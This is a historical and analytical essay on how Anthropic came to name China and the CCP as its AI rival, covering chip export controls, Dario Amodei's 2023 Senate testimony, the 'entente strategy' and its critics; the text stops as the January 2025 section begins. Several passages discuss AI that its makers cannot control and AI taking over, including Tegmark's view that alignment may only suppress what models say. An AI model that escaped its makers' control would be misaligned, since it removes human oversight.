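# How Anthropic came to name China as its rival in AI, 2024–2026

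## Anthropic and the rivals it named before October 2024

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that makes the AI model Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022, founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives a company some protection if shareholders sue it for failing to maximize profit. It has described itself as a safety company from the start, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) still introduced it that way on a podcast, while also counting it among the leading AI developers.

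From October 2024 Dario Amodei argued publicly that democracies have to stay ahead of autocracies in AI, and by 2026 Anthropic's policy papers named the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, as the main danger. In the interviews and papers of 2022 and 2023, the rivals are mostly other AI companies in California and London, and the dangers come from the technology itself or from whoever might misuse it. Those sources do mention China, however. Amodei also put control over who gets advanced chips first on his list when he testified to the US Senate in July 2023, and it later became one of the company's best-known demands.

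### Leaving OpenAI

The founders have given a rather mild account of why they left. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022), Daniela Amodei said that seven people moved together because they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with colleagues who already agreed with one another. They expected AI models to keep getting more capable as developers made them bigger and trained them on more data, a pattern that members of the group had measured in their work on "scaling laws". They also thought safety research had to be done on those big models, since models of different sizes misbehave in different ways. Dario Amodei added that they had been pursuing this bet inside a larger organization and came to want one that made every strategic decision with it in mind.

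Press accounts describe more of a quarrel. In a May 2021 Financial Times report, quoted in Matuschak's public research notes *Anthropic AI*, two people familiar with the split traced it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Fortune (2023) wrote that Dario Amodei left to build a more trusted model, and a later Fortune profile said the founders left partly because they worried that OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), a profile based on a visit to the company's offices, adds little detail. Daniela Amodei told Vox about a different vision for research, and another co-founder, Jack Clark, mentioned "stylistic differences".

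Senator Josh Hawley also asked Dario Amodei about the departure, at a hearing on 25 July 2023 that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records in full. Hawley said the press had given Microsoft's stake as a reason for it and invited Amodei to comment. Amodei answered Hawley's next question but did not comment on this.

The two versions are largely compatible. People who want an organization built entirely around safety may want it even more after their employer has taken a billion dollars from Microsoft. Neither version involves a foreign government. Anthropic came out of a disagreement among colleagues about how an American company should develop AI.

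### What a frontier lab needs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached at the time. In the essay *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic explained why a safety organization would want to be one. It argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models, including constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of having a model criticize and revise its own answers against a written list of principles. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require a large model. The company admitted that this puts it in an awkward position, because its safety research may speed up the development of the dangerous AI it is meant to guard against.

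Staying at the frontier takes compute, or computing power, which in practice means advanced chips. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, gave senators a rule of thumb that multiplies the number of chips used to train a model by their speed and by the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. The low ends of those ranges give nearly sixfold growth a year, or about thirtyfold in two years, and the high ends give twentyfold growth a year. Because two of the three factors depend on chips, a developer who cannot buy enough good ones has to make up the whole difference with better algorithms.

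The chips used to train AI models are expensive. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Amodei accepted $100 million as the rough order of magnitude for training a model like GPT-4 or Claude 2, and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked about training runs of $10 billion. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic raised $124 million at its launch and another $580 million within a year, most of the second sum from Sam Bankman-Fried and others at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. Google invested $300 million, and Fortune (2023) put its stake at about 10 percent. Mollman (2023) reported the Google deal under the headline *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger that will take on ChatGPT*, which defined Anthropic by its competitor. In September 2023, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion.

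Google was both a backer and a competitor of Anthropic, since it owns DeepMind, another frontier lab. Amodei told the Senate that the relationship with Google was mainly about hardware, because the investment came with a commitment to spend on Google's cloud, where Anthropic rented its chips. Anthropic did limit whose money it would take, and in 2024 it turned down Saudi investment on national security grounds.

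Anthropic also competed for staff, drawing its researchers from the same few hundred or few thousand people whom OpenAI and Google wanted. Vox found Anthropic advertising for a software engineer with a bachelor's degree and a few years' experience at $300,000 to $450,000 plus stock. Lawrence Berkeley, a US government laboratory, was offering a machine learning scientist with a doctorate $120,000 to $144,000. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that "talent density beats talent mass", meaning that a small group of very good researchers can keep up with a much larger one.

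### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Compute is also the one ingredient that a government has some hope of withholding from another country. Algorithms spread through papers and the people who know them, but advanced chips come from a handful of factories, most of them owned by TSMC in Taiwan. Those factories depend on machines from a few suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

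On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used that dependence. It required a license to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making advanced chips, to China, and it restricted the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip plants. The rule covered chips that met two thresholds, one for how fast a chip calculates and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. It included the data threshold because large models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, had two chips that met both thresholds, the A100 and H100. It responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that it could legally sell in China.

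A year later, on 17 October 2023, the Bureau closed that route. It replaced the test of link speed with measures of total performance and performance per unit of chip area, so that sellers could not avoid the license requirement by slowing the links or bundling smaller chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses too. To stop chips from reaching China through third countries, the Bureau also extended the requirement to some forty other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery.

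The US government had export controls on AI chips, with China as their declared target, nine months before Amodei asked the Senate to secure the chip supply chain. Anthropic came to support a policy that already existed.

### Two meanings of "rival"

"Rival" can mean a commercial competitor or a state rival, and most arguments about Anthropic and China switch between the two meanings. A commercial competitor is a company that competes for the same customers, staff, capital or technical lead. OpenAI has been one for Anthropic since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. A state rival is a government whose lead in AI someone presents as a danger to other countries.

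If OpenAI pulls ahead, Anthropic's investors lose money and, given how Anthropic sees itself, the industry may become less careful. The argument about a state rival is that other countries may lose the power to resist it if it pulls ahead. A company can outsell a commercial competitor, hire its staff, shame it, copy it or merge with it, and one legislature can change the laws that both live under. Governments usually deal with a state rival by denying it technology, protecting secrets, deterring it and negotiating treaties.

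Chinese AI companies sell models to some of the same customers as Anthropic, and they also answer to the CCP. A rule that keeps chips from them therefore holds back a state rival and weakens a commercial competitor. An American lab's support for such a rule doesn't by itself show which of the two it had in mind. The dates and wording of what Anthropic's leaders said before China became their main theme can help a little to tell.

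### The race with other companies

In a Future of Life Institute interview in March 2022, Dario Amodei listed the large language models then in existence: GPT-3 from OpenAI, "which we helped build", Gopher from DeepMind, LaMDA from Google, and others of similar size in China, South Korea and Israel. "Seems like everyone has one nowadays," he said. He listed China alongside two American allies and did not single it out. He worried about the models' behavior, which was open-ended and hard to predict, and that later models might act on goals that their makers had not intended and could not stop.

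By that spring Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude and, several employees told Vox, seriously considered releasing it to the public. The company decided against it for fear of feeding an arms race in language models. An engineer, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, said the company had something as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. This is the company's own account and a flattering one, but *Core views* tells the same story less dramatically. Anthropic kept Claude for safety research, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The race it was trying not to start was among companies releasing products to users.

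The body of that essay names no competing company and no country. It warns that fast progress "may trigger competitive races that could lead corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy systems. The harm comes from the race itself, regardless of who is winning, and a reader would not conclude that the right side has to come first. In the pessimistic scenario, one of three in the essay, Anthropic gathers evidence that safety techniques cannot work and sounds the alarm so that the world's institutions can stop the development of dangerous AI. The company kept to this rationale for some time. That December, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2023), repeated the essay's reasons for founding Anthropic almost word for word to a Senate forum in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*.

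Anthropic gave investors a different message. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained the company's fundraising documents and reported that it wanted as much as $5 billion over two years "to take on rival OpenAI" and enter more than a dozen industries. VentureBeat repeated the phrase the next day as evidence of the company's commercial turn. The words "rival OpenAI" came from the reporters. In the deck itself, Anthropic promised models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

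People who followed Anthropic disagreed about whom "anyone" covered. If it meant only newcomers, the company could keep pace with OpenAI without trying to pass it, which would fit what its leaders were telling journalists. But that is an odd thing to mean in a document that asks for billions of dollars. The plainer reading is that Anthropic told investors the race would end and that it intended to be among the winners. The deck was made to raise money, so it is not strong evidence of what the founders believed, though an essay on safety also has an audience to please. We can fairly conclude from the deck that by the spring of 2023 Anthropic was using the idea of a decisive lead, and that it meant one company's lead over others.

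Critics at the time disputed the same point. Vox doubted the company's reasoning that nobody can cause a race from behind, since Coca-Cola behaves differently because Pepsi exists, even though Pepsi trails it. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, who had been circulating a private assessment of how working at Anthropic affects the world, worried that wanting a reputation as a top lab gives the company a direct incentive to release more advanced models. David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said that developers felt trapped into racing and ought to agree to stop. He named Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but no Chinese company. In mid-2023, even critics of Anthropic's strategy saw the race as one among a few Western firms.

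### Race to the top

Anthropic answered these critics with the idea of a "race to the top", in which competition pushes AI companies toward safer practice. Amodei told Vox that if one company is conspicuously safer and invests more in safety research, the others will invest more too, because they do not want to look like "the unsafe guys". The first company then improves further, and the process repeats. In his account, it does not matter who ends up ahead, since the point is to get every company to improve. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that part of Anthropic's theory of change was, "paradoxically", to make other organizations more like Anthropic.

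His example was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network by taking it apart. He said OpenAI and DeepMind had begun to put more effort into it. In May 2023 OpenAI published a paper that used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in a much smaller model. An Anthropic researcher told Vox that the OpenAI team had come by a few weeks earlier to present a draft.

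It is hard to say how much of this was Anthropic's doing. Some of Anthropic's founders had done interpretability research at OpenAI before they left, so OpenAI may have been returning to a subject it already knew. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach makes a similar objection about the safety policies that the big labs later adopted. Regulators were pressing all the labs at once, which could also explain why the policies look alike. The race to the top may be real, but similar behavior at several labs doesn't show that it is, because one would see the same behavior without it.

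The mechanism requires a competitor that can see what Anthropic does, is free to copy it, and cares about its own reputation with customers, recruits, journalists or regulators. OpenAI and Google DeepMind meet these conditions about as well as any organization could. They hire from the same pool as Anthropic, sell to the same businesses and attend the same meetings in Washington. A government that wants AI for military or political advantage mostly does not meet the conditions. It may work in secret, it does not lose contracts by looking careless, and being made to look bad by an American company is unlikely to change its plans.

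China can still be influenced. Chinese researchers read Anthropic's papers like everyone else, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told the senators at the July 2023 hearing that America would need to agree on safety measures with China "as the first interlocutor". But governments would have to negotiate such an agreement. The race to the top, Anthropic's founding theory, does not explain how they would do so, and it became less useful as the company came to think of its chief rival as a state.

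*Core views* says little about all this. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, complained that it doesn't discuss anyone's incentives or how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. That goes a little too far, because the essay does suggest that developers may have more reason to invest in safety research if it also makes models more valuable. But it gives the idea only one sentence, which is too little when so much of the case for founding another frontier lab rested on it.

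Anthropic also declined to commit to a stronger form of cooperation that OpenAI had promised in its charter. Under the charter's "merge and assist" clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project has compatible values and comes close to building human-level AI first. Dario Amodei, the charter's main author, had championed the clause, but Vox noted that Anthropic had made no such promise. Clark said the company might do something similar if matters seemed close, but he thought the commitments that mattered had to come from governments, because the incentives of corporations, "including ours", were badly warped.

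### What Amodei asked the Senate for

Two weeks after Anthropic released Claude 2 to the public, Amodei testified to the Senate about what governments should do about AI. His written testimony warned of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" over the next two to three years. He was mostly worried about biological attacks by anyone with a grudge and a capable model, not about great-power rivalry. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI models could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed to make biological weapons. The models of the day filled in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that models two or three years on might fill in all of them, which would put large-scale attacks within reach of many more people.

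Amodei said much less about states. He remarked in passing that fast growth in AI's scientific and engineering skills "could also change the balance of power between nations". He also gave three reasons in the testimony why Anthropic builds AI despite such severe risks. One was that if the United States gave the technology up, it would hand the technology's power to "adversaries who do not share our values". He made this argument about state rivals in a single sentence and named no country.

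The recommendations in his 2023 testimony are more concrete, and the first is to control the chip supply chain. He wrote that the United States must secure that chain "in order to maintain its lead" while keeping the technology away from "bad actors". He described the chain as consisting of chip-making equipment such as lithography machines, the chips used for training, and finished AI models, which thieves could steal or developers could release without control. He added that several governments had already taken steps. By then the American rules of October 2022 were in force, and Japan and the Netherlands had announced controls on chip-making equipment.

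Amodei used the word "export" only once, in quotation marks, to describe the theft or uncontrolled release of models, and he did not write "export controls". But the quotation marks only make sense if the other two items can be exported in the ordinary sense, and Fox News reported the recommendation at the time as a call to limit exports of equipment.

Amodei's spoken answers followed the same pattern. Hawley asked whether the United States should restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei said he did not know a great deal about that and would rather think "in the other direction", about whether the products of America's supply chain "end up in places that we don't want them to be". This is the reasoning behind export controls, but Amodei said "places" where a later Anthropic paper named a government. He then raised the theft of AI models by "some state actor or criminal or rogue organization".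 When Hawley asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Amodei agreed that Taiwan was a hot spot and pressed for faster construction of chip plants in the United States. He said those plants might take five to seven years, while some of the frightening uses of AI were two or three years away.

The senators brought up China repeatedly, but Amodei did not name it. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked the witnesses who America's competitors were and whether China was the closest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said Britain was probably the closest. He had been in China a month earlier and thought people had slightly overstated the threat. He said Chinese labs clearly intended to lead, but were mostly building copies that were not nearly as good as the systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Bengio also answered Blumenthal's question, but Amodei did not.

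In his testimony, Amodei called for chip controls so that America would have enough of a lead to develop AI cautiously. Besides securing the supply chain, he wanted compulsory safety tests for new models and money for the science of testing. He accepted that strict tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary. A country that slows its own companies could lose its lead to one that does not, but he argued that controls on the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". At the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do right away. Amodei chose testing and auditing, and did not mention chips.

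Anthropic's later campaign for tighter chip controls grew out of a position it already held. More than a year before the October 2024 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked Congress to guard the chip supply chain and had tied the request to an American lead over unnamed adversaries. In that testimony, the request was one item in a program about testing. Anthropic later made it a separate cause and named the adversary, first as China and then as the CCP. The testimony did not include the entente strategy, Amodei's 2024 proposal that a coalition of democracies use a clear lead to set terms for other states.

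His reasons for avoiding the name in 2023 are unclear. He may have thought the matter was outside his expertise, as he more or less told Hawley about Chinese components. He may also have been cautious because he ran a small company and was talking to senators who had already made up their minds about Beijing. He was reluctant to name American companies too, and said he did not want to "call out" anyone when Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's safety testing with a weaker effort elsewhere. Not everyone at Anthropic was silent about China, as Clark had for years been writing *Import AI*, a newsletter that regularly covered Chinese research.

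Amodei was more willing to talk about China when an interviewer asked. About two weeks after the hearing, Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast why Chinese AI had underperformed. Amodei had spent a year at a US laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, but he had never been to China. He thought Chinese companies had concentrated on commercial products and neglected fundamental research on scaling, and that the release of ChatGPT had been "a starting gun" for them. He said the United States was "substantially ahead" and China was trying very hard to catch up. When Patel asked how China thought about the safety of advanced AI, Amodei said he did not really have a sense, but he was uneasy about people who assumed that China would not develop advanced AI.

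Earlier in the same conversation, he had said that AI would create "a big problem around the balance of power between countries", and that any plan for a good future had to solve it. His ideas for solving it were loose. He thought control of the most powerful systems would need some politically legitimate process that included elected authorities, the people who build the systems and everyone the systems affect. If Anthropic came to play a broad role, he said, the body overseeing it should widen to include "a whole bunch of different people from around the world".

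## The October 2024 essay and its alliance of democracies

In August 2023 Amodei had only loose ideas about how to keep AI from upsetting the balance of power between countries. In October 2024 he published a plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about 15,000 words on how the world might look if everything goes right with AI. Most of the essay is about medicine, the mind and poverty. The plan takes up a few paragraphs in the fourth of its five main sections, "Peace and governance", and Amodei calls it his "current guess" at how democracies could get the upper hand.

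### Powerful AI

The plan is about who controls what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he finds vague and too closely associated with science fiction. He defines a powerful AI as one that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment.

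The chips that train such a model can also run millions of copies of it afterwards, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate problems or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and the essay is about the five to ten years after it arrives.

The ability to run many copies of a model explains much of the essay's politics. Even if two governments had the same model, one with ten times the other's chips could run about ten times as many copies, so control over chips would still matter after both had built powerful AI.

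### The entente strategy

Amodei argues that democracies should be ahead when powerful AI arrives, because authoritarian states might otherwise overpower them and because a lead would let democracies prevent human rights abuses inside those states. He calls his plan for gaining this lead an "entente strategy".

Under Amodei's strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI and scale quickly by training ever larger models on ever more chips. It would also block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. This should give the coalition a clear lead, though Amodei allows that the lead may be temporary. The coalition would use it to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, offered to a growing group of countries if they support the coalition's strategy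 to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

As more countries accept the bargain, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they are better off accepting it too. They stop competing with the democracies, and in return they receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei hopes the coalition might then make its advantage durable and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

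Under the plan, democracies with better AI could also counter hostile propaganda and offer people in autocracies information and AI services that their rulers cannot block or monitor. Amodei imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to rob dictators of their power.

Amodei admits that this strategy will be very difficult. He says it will need close cooperation between governments and private AI companies, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to offer incentives and when to apply pressure. Anthropic is one of those companies, and would have commercial reasons to want plenty of chips and rapid scaling even without the strategy.

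In his Senate testimony, Amodei had wanted a lead in AI to allow time for safety rules at home. In the essay's section on peace and governance, the coalition of democracies would use its lead to set terms for other states. The section doesn't mention the earlier purpose.

### China and the word "entente"

Amodei names China only twice in the essay, though most readers took the plan to be about China. One mention uses China as a measure of wealth, saying that very fast growth could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head within five to ten years. The other comes at the start of the section on peace and governance, where he recalls that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalize China, says that this "very much didn't happen", and adds that the world seems headed for a second Cold War with a "resurgent authoritarian bloc". The passage implies that China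 belongs to this bloc. When he describes the entente, he refers only to "adversaries". The section uses words such as "authoritarian" and "autocracy" sixteen times and never mentions the CCP.

Readers easily inferred that the plan to deny adversaries chips was aimed primarily at China, since American chip controls had targeted it for two years. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, applied the strategy to Beijing point by point and urged the United States and its allies to adopt it within months. Still, the 2024 wording was less specific to China than Amodei's later statements. He described the adversary as a type of government, which a country can in principle change. In January 2025 he restated the choice as one between a unipolar and a bipolar world, and a year later he put the CCP first in a ranking of threats.

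Amodei took the word "entente" from RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has long advised the US government on defense. He says in a footnote that it is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that "lays out roughly the strategy I describe". RAND does not seem to have published a paper under that title, so his few paragraphs remain the main public statement of the idea. The word is French for "understanding", and historians use it for the alliance of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War, although Russia was then ruled by a tsar and was not a democracy.

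RAND's later publications on the subject took other approaches. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled how two countries can get stuck in a race that both would be better off leaving. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argued that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and said explicitly that this was not a strategy for winning the race. RAND's researchers need not agree with one another, so neither these papers nor Amodei's footnote shows whether RAND itself supported the entente.

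### What the plan takes for granted

The argument needs at least four things to be true:

1. AI will not favor democracy by itself.
2. A coalition of democracies can gain a clear lead in powerful AI.
3. It can keep the lead, or turn it into something lasting before the lead is gone.
4. The coalition stays democratic and in control of its AI.

Amodei argues that AI will not favor democracy, because it can help both sides of a conflict and seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, the usual tools of autocrats. Critics have disputed this part of his case least.

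The case for gaining a lead rests on chips and is fairly strong, because America and its partners control most of the supply chain. What the lead would achieve is less clear. In *The Race to What?*, a response to a later essay by Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should become secondary. Amodei's own argument early in *Machines of Loving Grace* supports this objection. He writes that intelligence is only one factor of production, and gives the example of an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots if it has run out of planes. He applies the idea to biology and economic growth, but not to the military superiority on which the entente depends.

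Another footnote gives reason to doubt that the coalition could keep its lead. Powerful AI can help to build still more powerful AI, which might keep a leader ahead. In 2024 Amodei expected this to happen but thought other factors would make its effect smaller than people imagine. In that case followers might well catch up, and the coalition would have to turn its advantage into weapons and alliances fairly quickly. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was warning that the same process could produce "a runaway advantage". That would make a lead easier to keep, but it would also make being behind far more frightening, for the coalition's adversaries as much as for its members.

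Amodei says least about the coalition itself. He set out to describe a world in which things go right, and when he touches on AI that does not share human aims, he remarks that "we're back to talking about risks". He therefore assumes throughout the essay that people will control AI, and does not argue for it. He also doesn't ask whether governments with so much power would stay democratic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that any group controlling a superintelligence would be powerful enough to escape political checks and balances. Amodei took up a version of that problem in 2026, but in October 2024 he wrote about how AI might make courts fairer and public services easier to use.

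### A race that nobody wins

Opponents of an AI race came to treat the essay as one of the main statements of the case for racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) puts Amodei beside Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who say that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), whose subtitle calls the race self-defeating, cites the essay for the view that a coalition of democracies should build superintelligence before anyone else, through an effort like the Manhattan Project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and lists Amodei among people who take seriously a military advantage large enough "to effectively take over the world". This overstates what he wrote, since he wants adversaries to accept a bargain and proposes no conquest. His plan is still ambitious, because it ends with every rival giving up the competition.

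The fullest objection, and one of the first, came the same month from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In *The Hopium Wars*, he reported that some people privately called the strategy "crush China", and he argued that it was against America's interests whatever one thinks of China.

Tegmark reads "scaling quickly" as code for racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively as soon as either builds AGI, since neither would be able to control it.

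Most of his essay defends that last claim. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and he says the exact date doesn't matter as long as AGI comes first. In his view, much of what companies call alignment trains a language model not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He expects the first AGI to be a hybrid of a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He also dismisses the idea that companies have a secret plan for controlling AGI, because a company with such a plan would have every reason to share it. Even if it lost the race, it would much prefer the winner to have its AI under control. He points out that Amodei agrees that AI smarter than people could take over, but the two disagree about whether its makers will lose control of it.

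Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, such as finding drugs or preventing road deaths. Each country would allow any tool that meets its safety standards, as it already does with medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify the risk. He compares this to the standard for jet engines, which must fail less than 0.0001 percent of the time per hour. The United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest, just as each regulates drugs for its own benefit. Later they could harmonize their rules and press the rest of the world to follow. He calls the result a détente.

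The RAND model helps locate the disagreement. In it, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them gets AGI. Abraham and colleagues find that both are likely to hurry when the advantage of being first looks larger than the risk of hurrying. When the risk looks larger, they may still hurry, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Tegmark's suicide race is an extreme case, in which getting AGI first is itself a disaster. Two governments would have every reason to stop if both believed him and each knew that the other did, but the race would continue if either doubted him.

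Amodei does not dismiss the danger. Corr notes that in 2023 he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 25 percent. His best answer to Tegmark came in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he calls the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable". He says the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that one company's restraint would hardly delay it. He adds that authoritarian countries would carry on even if all the democracies stopped, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. He instead proposes a buffer, in which the democracies would deny the autocracies chips for a few years and "spend" the time they gain on building AI more carefully, while staying comfortably ahead.

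This repeats the Senate testimony's argument for breathing room. It is a better argument than the one he made in 2024 because it uses the lead to improve safety, but it succeeds only if the democracies use the extra time for that purpose and a few years are enough. They may not be enough if Tegmark is right about how little anyone knows about controlling AGI.

Two of Amodei's own remarks also weaken his argument. He assumes China would press on whatever America did, yet in 2023 he called the release of ChatGPT "a starting gun" for Chinese companies, which suggests they are partly responding to American progress. He also thinks rival governments might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons, because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." Tegmark relies on the same kind of self-interest, since a dictatorship has no more use than a democracy for an AI it cannot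 control. Tegmark's argument is weak on trust, because a government may believe its own scientists will manage the problem, and he says little about how either country would check what the other was training.

### What a rival might do first

The entente also depends on adversaries waiting while the coalition pulls ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give reasons to doubt that adversaries would wait. They argue that a state that feels threatened by a rival's AI project can sabotage it fairly easily, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on datacenters. They call the resulting standoff MAIM, for mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think the AI powers are already in it. If they are right, the entente is in most danger when it is working, because a government that expects to face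 a "superior foe" later has a reason to act while it still can.

The bargain is partly a threat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how the first country with superintelligence could forcibly shut down every other AI program, and treats Amodei's proposal as a milder version in which the leading democracies apply diplomatic pressure. But that pressure would be backed by an army that nobody could resist, which makes it hard to distinguish from coercion.

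Corr defends the plan as a way to secure peace. He would offer China the civilian benefits of AI if Beijing ends its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The offer could be very attractive. Amodei expects powerful AI to cure most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan, and few governments would want to justify to their citizens a decision to refuse those benefits.

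In Corr's version, AI then defeats Chinese censorship, and Chinese citizens build a movement strong enough to bring democratic reform. Amodei's idea of an AI Popović in everyone's pocket serves much the same purpose. The problem is that the CCP would be accepting a technology whose suppliers have publicly said they hope it will end the party's rule. Corr thinks autocrats might even lift censorship voluntarily in exchange for benefits on this scale, but he gives no example of a ruling party that has done so.

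Amodei's 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, suggests a better reply. He worries that a country with powerful AI could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. It might also win through surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would seem appropriate. He was writing about the danger of an autocracy in the lead, but if democracies led, their rivals would likewise have no obvious occasion to strike. He could add that the democracies would face the same threat from the other side if they held back. But a government that believed him about the submarines would have more reason to strike early.

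### Autocratic or aggressive

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, responds to Amodei's 2026 essay but objects on political grounds to the division of the world into democracies and autocracies that he had used since 2024. The word "entente" reminds the writer of the alliances that turned a local conflict into a world war in 1914. The writer argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, another sees this as aggression and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. The writer adds that an arms race would be very profitable for Anthropic.

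The article's main argument is that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, while other countries should care whether a state is aggressive. The writer considers the United States more aggressive than China, citing evidence that includes the Vietnam War, the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland. A democratic lead in AI, the writer argues, would therefore give the most dangerous technology in history to the more dangerous country.

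Amodei has a good answer to part of this. In 2024 he already wanted a lead partly to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries, so foreign aggression was never his only concern. In 2026 he explained why AI would make those abuses worse. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but a dictator with powerful AI would not need them. Even if several great powers balanced one another, each could hold down its own population indefinitely, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He says he singles out China because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. The article also treats China's record abroad too favorably, since it mentions none of the disputes on Corr's list, not even Taiwan.

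The critic's objection about American conduct is harder to answer. Amodei would let democracies use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he would treat some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. Most of these limits protect a democracy's own citizens. They do much less for a foreign country that the coalition's strongest member has decided to attack, and if the entente worked as intended, no other state would be strong enough to stop that member.

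## The January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and chip export controls

In October 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to keep advanced chips from "adversaries", whom he did not name. Three months later he named China in a Wall Street Journal op-ed written with Matt Pottinger, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). Pottinger had been Donald Trump's deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021 and chaired the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They warned that if the United States failed to lead in AI, another nation, "most likely China", could surpass it economically and militarily.

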